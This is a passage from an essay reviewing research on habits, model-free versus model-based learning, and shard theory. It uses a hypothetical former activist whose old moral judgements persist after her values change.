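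This comes close to meeting the criterion for a cognitive shard. The participants had been told that the points no longer counted, and their choices showed that they understood this, yet the points still affected what they thought of. But their values had not changed. They wanted money in both parts of the experiment, and only the way to earn it was different. None of these experiments included people who had given up something they used to care about, as a woman who has stopped believing in her movement has.

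The worst months also came to mind slightly more often than the middling ones, so people might think of whatever is extreme. A larger experiment, with 1,787 people, tested this by making the months subtract between 1 and 12 points for half of the participants. Across both groups, months with higher values came to mind more often (one-tailed p = 0.0045). If people thought of the values furthest from zero, the group that lost points would have thought most often of the months that subtracted the most, but they didn't.

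Among those who could only lose points, however, old values had no detectable effect. Morris and colleagues suggest that a pull towards extreme values may have cancelled the pull towards good ones, or that only gains create this kind of habit. If only gains do, a movement that applauds talk of power would leave its members with stronger habits of thinking about power than one that punishes silence about it. But this is a guess, because the difference between the two groups was not significant (one-tailed p = 0.09).

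### Looking for the worst and finding the best

In the last two experiments, people's old values favored exactly the wrong options. Morris and colleagues asked some people which meal they would most want someone to cook for them that evening, and others which they would least want. People looking for a bad meal were more than six times as likely to think of one they liked as people looking for a good meal were to think of one they disliked.

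This could happen just because people like more meals than they dislike. The months don't have this problem, since half can be worth more than average and half less. After learning the points again, some of the 395 participants had to name the best month and others the worst. Good months intruded on the search for the worst more than bad months intruded on the search for the best, with odds about 1.6 times as high. Morris and colleagues call this result preliminary because it combines two rounds of data, only one of which was significant by itself.

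The intrusions suggest that people can't search their memory for low values as easily as for high ones. If value were just a label used for searching, they should be able to do both equally well, as a shopper can look for cars either above or below a certain price. People probably don't think of a good meal just to compare it with the bad one, because then people looking for the best meal should have thought of bad ones just as often.

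This would mean that a convert can't keep the old ideas away just by deciding to look for the opposite of what she used to look for. The former activist might resolve to start with the stronger party's side of the story and still think first of how that party could have abused its position.

That extrapolates from dinners and months to moral judgement, which none of these experiments tested. Moral judgement may work differently, for example because people feel they have to defend their verdicts. The experiments also provide little evidence about how long such habits last. Participants learned the point values in a single session and then made one decision, and nobody checked whether the 12-point month still came to mind a week later. The food preferences were much older and seem to have had stronger effects, as one would expect if practice matters. But the two kinds of experiment measured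 the effect differently, so the comparison is rough.

### What the habit saves

Morris and colleagues chose situations in which the habit was useless. To show why people might have it, they simulated an agent with 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. The agent can look up cached values instantly. Working out what an action is worth in the present situation takes 1 unit, and carrying out an action takes 25. An agent that evaluates every action has time to act only once, while one that relies entirely on cached values can act 41 times but makes worse choices.

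The best strategy depended on the correlation between cached and present values. When they matched perfectly, the agent earned most by following the cached values without evaluating any actions. When the correlation was between 0.25 and 0.75, it did best by evaluating between 2 and 12 of the actions with the highest cached values. Evaluating all thousand actions or a random few was never best. But with only 20 possible actions and a high cost of acting, evaluating all of them was nearly as good.

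A rough calculation with the same settings shows where the gain comes from. An action's value here is the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average action. If the correlation is 0.5, the action with the highest cached value is worth about 1.6 on average, and doing such an action 41 times gives a total of about 66. If the agent instead evaluates the seven actions with the highest cached values and takes the best, that action is worth about 2.6. Each decision then takes 7 + 25 = 32 units, so there is time for 32 decisions, and the total is about 82. Evaluating all thousand actions finds one worth about 3.2, but leaves time to do it only once.

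In these simulations, the cached values are always a correct average of past rewards, but they stop being a good guide when the agent's values change. The calculation can be extended to that case. If the old scores are uncorrelated with the new values, the seven old favourites are no better than seven random actions, and the best of them is worth about 1.35. If the correlation is −0.5, so that actions that used to seem good now tend to be bad, the best of the seven is worth about −0.2. The agent then does slightly worse than if it had picked an action at random, even though it correctly evaluates every option it considers.

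A habit of this kind therefore hinders a convert more the further her values have moved. Someone who leaves a movement over its methods but keeps most of its ideals would still find many of her old ideas worth considering. If she rejected the ideals too, reasoning carefully about the options that occurred to her would not make up for the good options that didn't.

### Reusing a sequence of steps

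People may also save effort by reusing whole sequences of steps in their plans. Éltető and Dayan (2023), in *Habits of Mind*, built a computer model of this. It starts from *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method that plans by trying out possible moves in simulation, finishing each attempt with random moves, and counting how often it succeeds. Their version scores a move a as

Q(a) = w/n + c√(ln N/n) + h × p(a)

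The planner has tried the move n times in simulation and succeeded w times, so w/n is the move's success rate. The middle term is a bonus for moves that the planner has rarely tried. N is the total number of tries from the current position, and c, which sets the size of the bonus, was 1. The last term represents habit, where p(a) is how predictable the move is from the steps before it, given the sequences that the planner has used. Éltető and Dayan set h, the weight given to habit, to 5.

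Suppose the planner has tried two moves six times each and both succeeded three times. The first two terms are the same for both moves. If past sequences make one move 60 per cent likely and the other 10 per cent likely, the habit term adds 3 to the first and 0.5 to the second, a gap of 2.5. Success rates can differ by at most 1, so after the same number of tries, the familiar move would score higher even if it had always failed and the other had always succeeded. The model also learns from its earlier plans, both good and bad.

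When several steps predict each other strongly enough, the planner can treat them as a single move and skip the positions in between. Éltető and Dayan tested the planner on puzzles that required filling a silhouette with four blocks, each new block touching one already placed. In some puzzles, the same two or three blocks always went together. During 19 practice puzzles, the planner could examine up to 50 positions per puzzle, and it solved nearly all of them with or without habits. Éltető and Dayan then lowered the limit to 12, 8, 5 and finally 1. As the limit fell, the planners with habits kept solving more of the puzzles that contained a familiar group of blocks than the ordinary planner did. Habits made no difference on the other puzzles.

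Some later puzzles had several solutions, including ones that split up the familiar group. The planners that could reuse whole groups tended to choose solutions that kept the group together. This shortened their search, and the planner with both kinds of habit examined the fewest positions before finding a solution.

These were all computer simulations, and Éltető and Dayan leave it to future experiments to test whether people plan like this. They cite a 2015 study by Huys and colleagues in which people working on a long planning problem increasingly repeated their earlier paths, or parts of them, even though these were not always the best. If people do reuse sequences this way, repetition may drive it, since Morris found no sign that people choose ready-made sequences of button presses based on the rewards those sequences earned before.

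A puzzle with water jars shows how such a habit can survive. Suppose someone has jars that hold 14, 60 and 5 litres and needs 36 litres. She can fill the largest jar, then pour off enough to fill the 14-litre jar once and the 5-litre jar twice, which leaves 60 − 14 − 5 − 5 = 36. After several puzzles with this solution, she gets jars of 16, 37 and 5 litres and needs 11. The old steps still work, since 37 − 16 − 5 − 5 = 11. She could instead fill the 16-litre jar and pour off 5, but someone with a strong habit would probably find the longer solution first and stop there.

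She has no reason to notice, because she ends up with the right amount of water, so the habit stays as strong as before. If the largest jar held 40 litres, the old steps would leave her with 14 litres instead of 11, and she would have to look for another way. Similarly, nothing corrects the former activist's habit when the stronger colleague happens to be in the wrong.

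## Is model-free learning the right explanation?

The calculations for the former activist treated her habit as a cached value, which good results raise and bad ones lower. This explanation is attractive because, according to the editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, it agrees with classic habit theory that people respond to past rewards rather than current goals. That is why animals with long training carry on as before when the rewards change. But other mechanisms could also keep an old judgement going, including some that store no values and some that involve no habit at all.

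The difference matters to her because it determines the remedy. If the habit is a cached value, she has to make the old move and notice that it turns out badly. If it comes from repetition alone, noticing the bad result won't change the habit, and she has to practise a different move.

### Repetition without reward

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, propose that people form habits of doing whatever they have often done in a situation, regardless of how it turned out. In its simplest form, the rule for the strength of a habit, H, is

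H ← H + α(c − H)

Here c is 1 for the move the person makes and 0 for every other move she could have made. The rule has the same form as the one for cached values, but it doesn't include reward.

Suppose the former activist condemned the stronger party in every quarrel for years, so that her habit strength H is 1 for condemning and 0 for looking at the act first. She then condemns the stronger party eleven more times and finds every result worthless. With a learning rate of 0.1, those eleven results were enough to push the cached value of condemning below its rival's, but its habit strength stays at 1 because she is still doing it. If she instead reasons from her new values and forces herself to look at the act first, the old habit falls to 0.9 after one quarrel and 0.81 after two, while the new one rises to 0.1 and then 0.19. After seven quarrels, the new habit is stronger, at 0.52 against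 0.48.

Rewards still matter in this account, because people need a reason to make a move before they can repeat it. Her friends' applause may have started her asking about power, but the habit would have grown just as fast if they had been bored, provided she had kept asking. If imagined moves count as repetitions, going over old quarrels with remorse could even strengthen the habit, whereas remorse would weaken a cached value.

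The original evidence came from a computer simulation, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019). The simulated agents reproduced the classic result that well-trained animals keep responding after the outcome loses its value. The simulation showed that an agent can keep responding without cached values, but not that people lack them.

In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) varied how often participants made certain responses, while either holding the value of those responses constant or varying it separately. Responses that people had made more often during training became stronger habits at test, and the strength of these habits had little relation to value-based measures of habit. The study was a Registered Report, so a journal reviewed the plan before the results were in, which makes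 it less likely that the researchers selected a chance finding. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* also describes a bias towards repeating earlier choices that does not directly depend on past rewards. As people repeated their choices more, their goals had less influence on what they did.

In the experiments on what comes to mind for dinner, liking mattered more than frequency, which is some evidence on the other side. People may call options to mind according to their value but carry out familiar responses through repetition. If so, past rewards could explain why it occurs to the former activist that the manager is abusing his position, and repetition could explain why she then condemns him.

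In her Oxford doctoral thesis, *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain*, Collingwood (2025) tries to explain why researchers disagree. Experimenters define a habit as a response that a cue triggers regardless of reward, while computational modellers usually represent it with a rule that learns from reward. Following proposals by Miller and colleagues and by the neuroscientist Rafal Bogacz, she argues that the brain may compute more than one kind of prediction error. The rule for cached values uses a reward prediction error, r − Q, while the value-free rule uses an *action prediction error*, c − H, which measures how unusual an action was for that situation. A driver who always turns left at a junction and one day turns right would produce a large action prediction error, whether or not the new road was better.

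Collingwood looked for this signal in recordings of dopamine, a chemical messenger that many neuroscientists associate with reward prediction errors. The recordings came from the tail of the striatum, deep in the brains of mice, and action prediction errors matched them better than reward prediction errors did. She also reanalysed an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people had to respond under time pressure, and a model with a value-free habit best described most participants. Other researchers had collected both sets of data for their own purposes, and Collingwood presents her models as a proof of concept. Even so, a brain could use both rules, so they no longer look like competing definitions of the same thing.

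### Remembering instead of averaging

People might also learn from rewards without cached values, by using working memory, the short-term store that holds a phone number long enough to dial it. In a laboratory game, a player can remember that the blue picture was rewarded last time and pick it again. She may also have a value-free habit process, which makes a choice a little more automatic each time she repeats it. Together, these processes would make her choices follow the rewards and grow steadily firmer, as they would if she had cached values, even though neither process stores an average of past rewards.

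The two explanations make different predictions when the player has too much to remember. Suppose she forgets the right key for a picture, presses a wrong one and wins nothing. With a learning rate of 0.1, a cached value of 0.5 for that key would fall to 0.45, but a habit strength of 0.5 would rise to 0.55, making her more likely to repeat the mistake. Someone who joined a movement and copied its judgements before she understood them could pick up errors this way, even if nobody approved of the errors.

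The evidence for memory is stronger than the evidence for this particular combination. Huang, Mcdougle and Collins, in *A role for working memory in shaping the action policy*, used a simple learning task and found signs that working memory affects the rule for choosing actions that reinforcement learning trains. But they assume that value-based learning exists alongside working memory. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, took standard models of learning, replaced parts of them with artificial neural networks that could take almost any form, and checked which parts they needed to predict a large set of human choices. The successful models had separate, flexible memories that tracked the past in detail. They conclude that this calls into question the whole class of models in which people nudge a single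 reward prediction up or down after each outcome.

If they are right, the count of eleven corrections is too simple even for someone who does learn from results. One quarrel she remembers vividly, perhaps because she accused an innocent man, might change her more than ten she forgets. However, these findings are about how people learn during a task, and a detailed memory of recent results can't by itself explain why someone keeps a judgement that she has had years of reason to drop.

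### Planning with a mistaken model

Much of the evidence that people use cached values comes from the two-step (or two-stage) task, a game that Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. The player first presses left or right. Left brings up a green screen 70 per cent of the time and a yellow one 30 per cent of the time, and right does the reverse, as *Active inference and the two-step task* describes. She then makes a second choice on that screen and either wins or doesn't. The chances of winning drift throughout the game, so she has to keep learning.

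Suppose she presses left, gets the unlikely yellow screen, and wins there. A planner would press right next time to try to get back to yellow. A model-free learner would press left again, because left came before a win. A win typically makes players more likely to repeat their first choice, but they also take some account of whether the screen was the usual one. Researchers often concluded that players were using both kinds of learning.

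Feher da Silva and Hare, in *Humans are primarily model-based and not model-free learners in the two-stage task*, argue that a pure planner can produce the same mixture if she misunderstands the game. For example, a player who believes the left button itself is lucky today would press left again after the win on yellow, because she is planning with a faulty model of the game.

Feher da Silva and Hare came across the problem by accident, as they recount in *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*. They had designed a two-stage task to study habits, and got results that neither model-free nor model-based learning could explain. They suspected that people had misunderstood the task, so they replaced the abstract symbols and probabilities with a story about a physical system of causes and effects. Participants who heard the story behaved much more like pure planners. Simulations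 then confirmed that standard analyses could misclassify a confused planner as a partly model-free learner, and the researchers found that many real participants were confused.

This result has not settled the matter. When psychologists in Madrid gave the improved instructions to 59 students, they still found the usual mixture of model-free and model-based choices, even after excluding everyone who had answered a question about the rules incorrectly. Other students, who saw each option in a fixed position, showed a somewhat stronger model-free pattern on one of two measures. The task could therefore be partly detecting a link between a picture and a particular finger movement, which is different from a habit of judging.

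The doubt extends to findings that depend on the task. *Stronger Prejudices Are Associated With Decreased Model-Based Control* used the task to compare people with stronger and weaker prejudices. Its result fits the idea that prejudiced judgements are habits that planning fails to correct. But if misunderstanding the task lowers the score for planning, the more prejudiced participants may just have understood it less well. A similar worry applies to the game in which a chance win made players keep a goal, since some of them may have thought the win was evidence about the goal.

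The former activist could also be a muddled planner. Suppose she now wants every dispute decided on its merits but still believes that the stronger party in her office is nearly always at fault. Asking about power first is then a sensible way to find the culprit quickly. If a friend showed her that the stronger party was at fault in only six of the last twenty disputes, she should stop asking about power first, whereas she would keep doing so if it were a habit.

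### Several steps as one

People tie their shoelaces without deciding on each loop. Dezfouli and Balleine argued that ready-made sequences of this kind could explain the apparently model-free choices in the two-stage task. A player might decide at the start to press left twice. She gets the unlikely yellow screen, ignores it, presses left again and wins. She has learned only that "left, left" won. If she plans by choosing among whole sequences, she will repeat this one, and her first press will look model-free although she has no cached value for that press.

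Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, noticed that this explanation works only if all wins look alike. In the original game, every win leads to the same picture of money, so the player can link her sequence to "win" without noting which screen she was on. They replaced the single prize with scores from −5 to 5. To link sequences to outcomes in the new game, a player would have to track forty-four probabilities across eleven possible scores. It is much easier to remember what each choice on each screen is worth. A planner who does this credits a high score to "left on yellow". Since she would normally reach yellow by pressing right, the score gives her no reason to repeat "left, left".

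In two experiments with the new scoring, players still showed the model-free pattern, but the same players also showed signs of choosing whole sequences by planning. This fits Morris's later failure to find that people pick sequences out of habit. People may have sequences ready but choose among them by thinking about where they lead.

Morris and Cushman assume that model-free choice is what people ordinarily mean by habit, and they acknowledge that Miller and colleagues dispute this. Their argument also works only if players understood the game the way the new scoring encouraged. So the experiments are good evidence that sequences can't explain everything, but they don't rule out muddled models.

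A judgement can be a sequence as well. The former activist might find the stronger party, think of ways it could have abused its position, and condemn it, all in one run. Someone in the middle of a sequence does not use new information. If the manager admits his mistake while she is listing his possible abuses, the admission may not change her verdict. But she chose the sequence by planning, so she should no longer start it once she sees no value in condemning him. Sequences could therefore explain why she ignores facts in the middle of a judgement, but not why she still begins it.

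### The trouble with producing habits in people

Long training produces habits in rats but has worked poorly in people. For years, the only demonstration was a 2009 study by Tricomi and colleagues, in which 31 people pressed keys for two snacks and then ate as much as they wanted of one. Afterward, those who had trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than those who had trained for one.

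de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five attempts to produce habits by extra training, and all of them failed. In the first, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. One group practised twice with each cue and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Both groups mostly stopped responding to the cue for that wrist, and the longer training made no reliable difference. In a version with unpleasant noises, even 96 rounds of practice with each cue did not make people less flexible than four rounds did.

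A third experiment used coins that lost their value in an imaginary stock market crash, and the last two repeated Tricomi's study. In one of these, people who trained for three days averaged 11,407 responses, compared with 2,105 for those who trained for one day. After eating their fill of M&Ms or popcorn, both groups cut back equally on responses for that snack.

Participants in all five experiments made some responses for outcomes that had become worthless, but de Wit and colleagues could not increase those responses with practice. They suggest that a few days may be too short, citing a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a habit, with a range from 18 to 254. People in a quiet laboratory may also find it easy to override a habit. Tricomi's participants lay in a noisy brain scanner, which might have made this harder. Both suggestions leave open the possibility of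 habits of judging, since people in a movement can practise for years and their quarrels are usually noisy.

Another result in the same literature is harder to explain by model-free learning. In studies that de Wit and colleagues review, people who planned more in the two-stage task also adjusted better when an outcome lost its value, but how much they relied on model-free learning was unrelated to how well they adjusted. If cached values caused old responses to persist, the most model-free people should have persisted most. Either the two-stage task measures model-free learning badly, or model-free learning does not cause the persistence.

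Later experimenters had some success inducing habits by moving training out of the laboratory. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a mobile game that people played in their daily lives. Longer training made them less sensitive to a reward losing its value, as it does in rats. However, the more engaged players tended to stay flexible, although they got more practice and more rewards. In an exploratory analysis, model-free learning was associated with flexible behaviour rather than habit. This is the opposite of what the cached-value explanation predicts, and closer to what one would expect if reward keeps people attentive to what they are doing.

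*Taxing working memory shifts the balance from goals to stimulus-response habits* gave half its participants a second task that occupied their working memory while they had to adjust to changes in the value of outcomes. The extra task made them rely more on old responses. De Wit and colleagues also describe some evidence from ordinary life. In a field experiment, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate it there even when it was stale, but the habit did not predict how much stale popcorn they ate in a meeting room.

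The tests remain a problem. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) tried the other standard test, in which a response that used to earn a reward now prevents it, and it did not reveal habits either (*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*). In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, repetition did not change people's habitual responses but made those responses feel more automatic. A convert who reports that the old question "just pops up" may therefore be right about how it feels, even if repetition hasn't increased the question's influence on her decisions.

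### Explanations without a habit

The simplest alternative is that the former activist never quite dropped her old belief or goal. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) discuss a professor who tries to enter his office building by a door he knows is closed for renovation. Some psychologists think that a goal, perhaps one he isn't aware of, still directs him there. Wood and colleagues reply that the familiar setting triggers the response whatever his goals are. Experiments can be ambiguous in the same way. *Kicking the habit* (2018) re-examined a test that seemed to show habits in people and found that participants knew enough about the outcomes that they could have been acting on purpose.

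A bet might help to separate the two. Before the former activist hears the details of a quarrel between colleagues, a friend could offer her even money on which of them broke the agreement. If she consistently picks the more powerful one, she probably still believes that power predicts guilt. If she refuses to bet without more facts but asks about power anyway, a leftover belief is less likely.

She may also have a current reason to judge in the old way. Her friends from the movement might still admire her for it, and she might be deliberately seeking their admiration. *The evaluation of devaluation* raises this problem for experiments with food. A participant who is full may keep earning snacks because she wants some for later or worries about what others will think of her. She seems to act from habit only because the experimenter removed one of her reasons and left the rest. To avoid this,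 the study made the unwanted outcome cost money. A similar test for the former activist would be whether she judges the same way when nobody will learn her verdict.

Another candidate is the *alief*, which the philosopher Tamar Gendler described in 2008 as a reaction in which an impression, a feeling and an urge to act arrive together, whatever the person believes. Visitors to a glass walkway above the Grand Canyon can be certain that it will hold them and still tremble and want to step back. An alief can come from long practice, in which case "alief" and "cognitive shard" may describe the same reaction. But people don't need practice to fear a drop. The former activist might likewise flinch at a manager's raised voice because of a fear much older than her politics. In that case, a written account of the same quarrel should affect her less, even if it states just as clearly who has the power.

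Several explanations could be true of her at once, and one observation will rarely tell them apart. The table lists what each predicts about her habit of condemning the stronger party. These predictions are inferences from the explanations, since the experiments used pictures, shocks and snacks rather than moral judgments. "Worthless" here means that someone she trusts tells her that putting the weaker party ahead has no value in itself.

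| Explanation | Repetition without reward | Time pressure | Being told that the outcome is now worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached value | Weakens the habit | Increases its influence, because a stored score is quick to use | No change until she makes the move and finds the result poor |
| Value-free habit | Strengthens the habit | Increases its influence | No change until she has practised another move |
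| Planning with a mistaken world model | No direct effect | Makes her judgements less consistent, because she has less time to plan | She stops, unless she wrongly thinks the move brings something else she wants |
| Working memory with a value-free habit | Strengthens the habit | Increases its influence, as does a second task | She stops while she keeps the news in mind, and may slip back when distracted |
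| Action sequence | Binds the steps together more tightly | Makes her more likely to run through all the steps without checking | She no longer starts the sequence, but may finish one already under way |
| Old belief never dropped | No direct effect | Little effect, unless she was hiding the belief | No change if she privately rejects what she hears |
| Continuing approval | She stops, if the approval stops too | Little effect | No change while the approval continues |
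| Alief | Not needed, and the reaction may fade if nothing bad follows the cue | Increases its influence | Little or no change |

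## When an old habit and a new value conflict, which decides?

In some quarrels the former activist condemns the stronger party out of old habit, before she has heard the facts. In others she catches herself and asks who promised what. There are two main accounts of why. The first, from neuroscience, is that the brain relies on whichever system's estimate is more certain. The second is shard theory, in which many learned influences count for or against each plan, and she follows the plan with the highest total.

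### Trusting the more certain system

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain uses both a planner and a store of cached values, working in parallel. In their model, each system estimates how good an action is and how uncertain that estimate is, and the brain uses the less uncertain estimate for each action. Uncertainty here means ignorance, not risk. Someone who knows that a coin is fair is certain of the odds even though she can't predict the next toss.

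The two systems make different kinds of error. The planner learns a lot from little experience, because one new fact can change its estimates for every action. But its errors build up with each step it looks ahead, especially if it skips some branches to save time. Looking up a cached value adds no such error, but cached values need much more experience to become accurate.

A made-up example shows why long training favours the habit. (Daw and colleagues used more complicated formulas.) Suppose that after n quarrels, the uncertainties are

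planner: 0.05/n + 0.01k

cached value: 0.25/n + 0.01

where k is the number of steps the planner has to look ahead. In the first few quarrels the planner is more certain. If it has to look three steps ahead, the cached value becomes more certain after ten quarrels, and if it has to look two steps ahead, after twenty. If the result follows in a single step, the planner always stays ahead.

Rats show a similar pattern. After long training, they keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want, but they go to the food tray, which is one step closer to eating, less often. Daw and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence about the tray is weaker. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods stay flexible even after long training, which, according to the theory, is because they have less experience with each action. The model reproduced all of these results in simulations, but Daw and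 colleagues built it to explain findings they already knew about, so this is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

The theory also offers a new explanation of why the rats that sucrose had made ill cut back on the first action in their sequence only after tasting it again. The usual explanation is that they had to taste it to learn that they now disliked it. Daw and colleagues suggest instead that the planning system already had this information, and that tasting the sucrose gave that system control by reducing its uncertainty. If so, rats with damage to the system that stores cached values shouldn't need to taste it again. Similarly, the former activist might learn more from watching colleagues shame an innocent manager than from reading that this can happen, even if she believed what she read.

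### Just after a change of values

Suppose she has been through 500 quarrels, and the planner has to search three steps ahead. The cached value of condemning the stronger party is 0.9, with an uncertainty of 0.0105. After her values change, the planner estimates the value of the same move at 0, with an uncertainty of 0.0301. The rule therefore picks the cached 0.9, which is less uncertain. Her change of mind did not make the cached value less certain, because its certainty comes from the 500 old quarrels.

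These uncertainties are variances, so if both systems were estimating the same thing, their answers would typically differ by about 0.2, the square root of 0.0105 + 0.0301. They differ by 0.9, so an outside observer would strongly suspect that one of them is out of date. The rule doesn't detect this because it compares only the uncertainties, not the estimates.

She wouldn't condemn the stronger party every time, because the model also includes some randomness in choice. With two possible moves, the probability of the old one is

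P(old) = e^(βQ_old) / (e^(βQ_old) + e^(βQ_new))

where β sets how consistently she picks the move with the higher value. She has hardly practised looking at the act first, so the value of that move comes from the planner. Suppose it is 0.8. With β at 5, she condemns the stronger party about 62 per cent of the time. If the planner supplied both values, she would do so only about 2 per cent of the time. Daw and colleagues mention that the brain might instead average the two estimates, giving more weight to the more certain one. The old move would then be worth about 0.67, and she would make it about 34 per cent of the time.

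A dramatic break with the movement might help her. Daw and colleagues expect the planner to have the advantage after a surprising change in what leads to what, because less past experience is still relevant. It is an extrapolation to apply this to a change of values, but if it holds, she might treat only her last three quarrels as relevant. The cached value's uncertainty would then be about 0.093 and the planner's about 0.047, so the planner would take over. Someone who drifted away from the movement would not get this help. But if life soon feels settled and her old experience seems relevant again, she could slip back before she has practised another way of judging.

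Pressure should have the opposite effect. If she has to judge while several people are shouting, each step of planning becomes less reliable, so the cached value is more likely to decide. Planning also takes time and effort, as Kool and colleagues point out, so she might rely on the habit just because it is easier. In that case, a good reason to be careful, such as having to defend her verdict at a hearing, should make her plan again. If she relies on the habit because her brain rates it as more accurate, such a reason might not be enough.

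Old stored values can also affect her when she does plan. Computer programs that plan often look only a few steps ahead and rely on stored values for everything beyond that, and Daw and colleagues think that brains may do the same. The former activist might work out that if she condemns the manager, he will have to apologise in front of everyone. If she stops there, she has thought ahead, but her judgement still depends on the stored value of that scene, which is high because such scenes used to delight her friends.

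### Adding up the bids

In Daw and colleagues' account, both systems pursue the same ends and disagree only because one is less accurate. Shard theory allows for influences that pursue different ends. Pope and Turner's main example, which *shard theory is it true for humans* also discusses, is a baby who likes juice.

At first the baby has only a reflex. When juice reaches his tongue, the reward strengthens whatever made him grab and drink the juice in front of him. Later he learns enough about the room to keep track of juice he can't see. One day he happens to turn round when the juice is behind him. Seeing it triggers the reflex, he drinks, and the reward strengthens turning round too. Since he was representing the juice as behind him when he turned, that thought becomes a cue for turning. His habit now responds to his world model, so it can start before he sees the juice.

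Next, he learns to predict what his movements will bring into view, and rewards strengthen a tendency to make the movements he predicts will lead to juice, which is a crude form of planning. By then he also has other shards, such as one for the company of friendly adults. If he kept turning from the juice to an adult and back, he would get neither, so he learns to settle on one plan. Shard theorists call the shards' influence on this choice *bidding*. An active juice shard makes him more likely to choose plans that he expects to lead to juice, while other active shards make him more or less likely to choose other plans.

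A single shard can include several mental steps. In CHAI's example of the smiling friend, the reward can also strengthen the thought of telling a joke. The former activist's shard might include asking who is stronger, remembering what that person did last year, and drafting a rebuke.

Shard theory has no agreed formula for bidding, but a weighted sum captures the idea:

score of a plan = Σ aᵢ × bᵢ

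Here aᵢ is how strongly the present situation activates shard i, and bᵢ, between −1 and 1, is how strongly that shard counts for or against the plan. Suppose the former activist has two relevant shards, her old one about power and a newer one about fairness. For the power shard, b is 1 for condemning the manager and 0 for hearing both sides. For the fairness shard, b is −1 for condemning the manager and 1 for hearing both sides.

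When the manager raises his voice in a meeting, her power shard activates at 0.9 and her fairness shard at only 0.4. Condemning him scores 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and hearing both sides scores 0.4, so she condemns him. At home that evening, the power shard is at 0.2 and the fairness shard at 0.8, so condemning him scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and hearing both sides scores 0.8. Her shards are the same, but their activation levels have changed. She can therefore sincerely resolve in the evening to hear both sides next time and still condemn him in the morning.

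She can still use the evening to change what happens in the morning. For example, she could ask her colleagues to send written accounts of their disputes, so that nobody is shouting when she forms a view. Similarly, shard theorists point to people who seek therapy because they would rather not be afraid of spiders. These theorists also expect a shard to fade if other shards outbid it often enough, whereas a cached value would stay the same.

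### What reflection adds

Bidding alone doesn't easily explain sudden change. A person who has enjoyed pork for decades can read an argument against eating meat and give pork up the same day, at home and in restaurants. If her behaviour depended only on the sum of well-practised influences, it should change more slowly.

One extension of shard theory therefore adds a general planner, which looks for plans that satisfy the shards as a whole and can also reason about the shards themselves. Reasoning about them is difficult because many shards are simple rules with no stated purpose. "When there is a quarrel, find the stronger party" could express a wish to protect the weak or a distrust of authority, or it could be a leftover that no longer serves a purpose. When the former activist reflects on her habit, she has to choose among these readings. She may choose badly, and the extension uses such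 mistakes to explain why people argue themselves into tidy ideologies that don't suit them.

She also has to notice the rule before she can reason about it. A shard may affect how she reacts without her knowing why, so she has to infer the rule from her own behaviour. For example, she might realise that she asked about power before she knew what the deadline was. Once she can put the rule into words, she can look for exceptions and ask other people to point out when she follows it.

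Some shard theorists describe moral philosophy as a negotiation between old shards and a new one. Suppose a man has shards against stealing and killing, but they don't help him choose a charity. He considers utilitarianism, which judges acts by how much they increase total welfare. It helps him choose, but it also applies to stealing and killing, so he looks for cases where it conflicts with his old judgements. When he finds one, he can adjust the new principle, limit it to questions like which charity to choose, or give it up.

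If reflection works like this, it can miss a stale habit. Suppose the former activist tests the principle that disputes should be decided on their merits. She imagines two neighbours arguing over a fence and sisters arguing over an inheritance, and finds nothing to object to. If she doesn't think of a quarrel with a manager, nothing activates her old shard, and she adopts the principle without noticing the conflict. If she does think of one, and concludes that power should count for more at work, she then endorses asking about power there. The habit is still a cognitive shard, but it no longer conflicts with her values.

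### Objections to shard theory

Some critics say shard theory is hardly a theory, since many researchers already assumed that neural networks were collections of simple rules of thumb. They are more interested in how such rules combine into larger parts that pursue goals, and how those combine into still larger ones. They think shard theorists neglect this question in their eagerness to deny that people maximise a single goal. A related complaint is that the theory starts with reflexes and ends with parts that bargain like small agents, but doesn't explain the steps in between. Defenders admit this gap, but reply that the theory goes beyond calling the mind a heap of shallow rules, and was always about how simple rules interlock and gradually build up intelligence.

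The objection matters for the former activist because a goal-directed part would be harder to get rid of than a reflex. One could test which she has by giving her a written account of a quarrel without names or job titles. With no cue to trigger a reflex, she should judge by what is on the page, but a goal-directed part might lead her to start working out from the wording who is in charge.

Another objection, from *shard theory is it true for humans*, is that shard theory emphasizes context, much as conditioning does, but doesn't address *top-down* influences, such as an explicit goal that shapes what a person learns in many situations. These influences may make the learning of values less local. If they are strong, the decision to judge people by what they did could change how she learns from quarrels at work, at family dinners and online, all at once. Her old habit would then be much less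 of a problem than shard theory suggests.

The experiments with months and points suggest that top-down control is incomplete, since instructions didn't fully cancel the old points. But the remaining effect was small, so top-down control may have removed most of the old points' influence.

A third objection is that shard theory gives genes too small a role. Shard theorists assume that most brain circuits start out more or less random and that genes supply only crude reward circuits. However, twin studies attribute roughly 40 per cent of the variation in people's political values to genetic differences, and often find that a shared upbringing has little effect.

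Shard theorists reply that genes can influence values without encoding them. For example, genes might affect how quickly some parts of the brain learn, or how much a person enjoys an argument, which could make some political movements more attractive to that person than others. This indirect influence might also explain why some traits become more heritable with age, since adults have had longer to find the ideas and company that suit them. The reply seems reasonable, but it makes shard theory harder to test because it allows almost any amount of genetic influence.

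Even if the theory survives, the genetic evidence suggests another explanation for the former activist's behaviour. She may always have been quick to suspect people in charge. That trait could have led her to join the movement, and she would still have it after leaving. An old school friend might remember whether she was already asking who held the power when she was fifteen. If she was, her ten years in the movement can't be the whole explanation.

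### One world model or several

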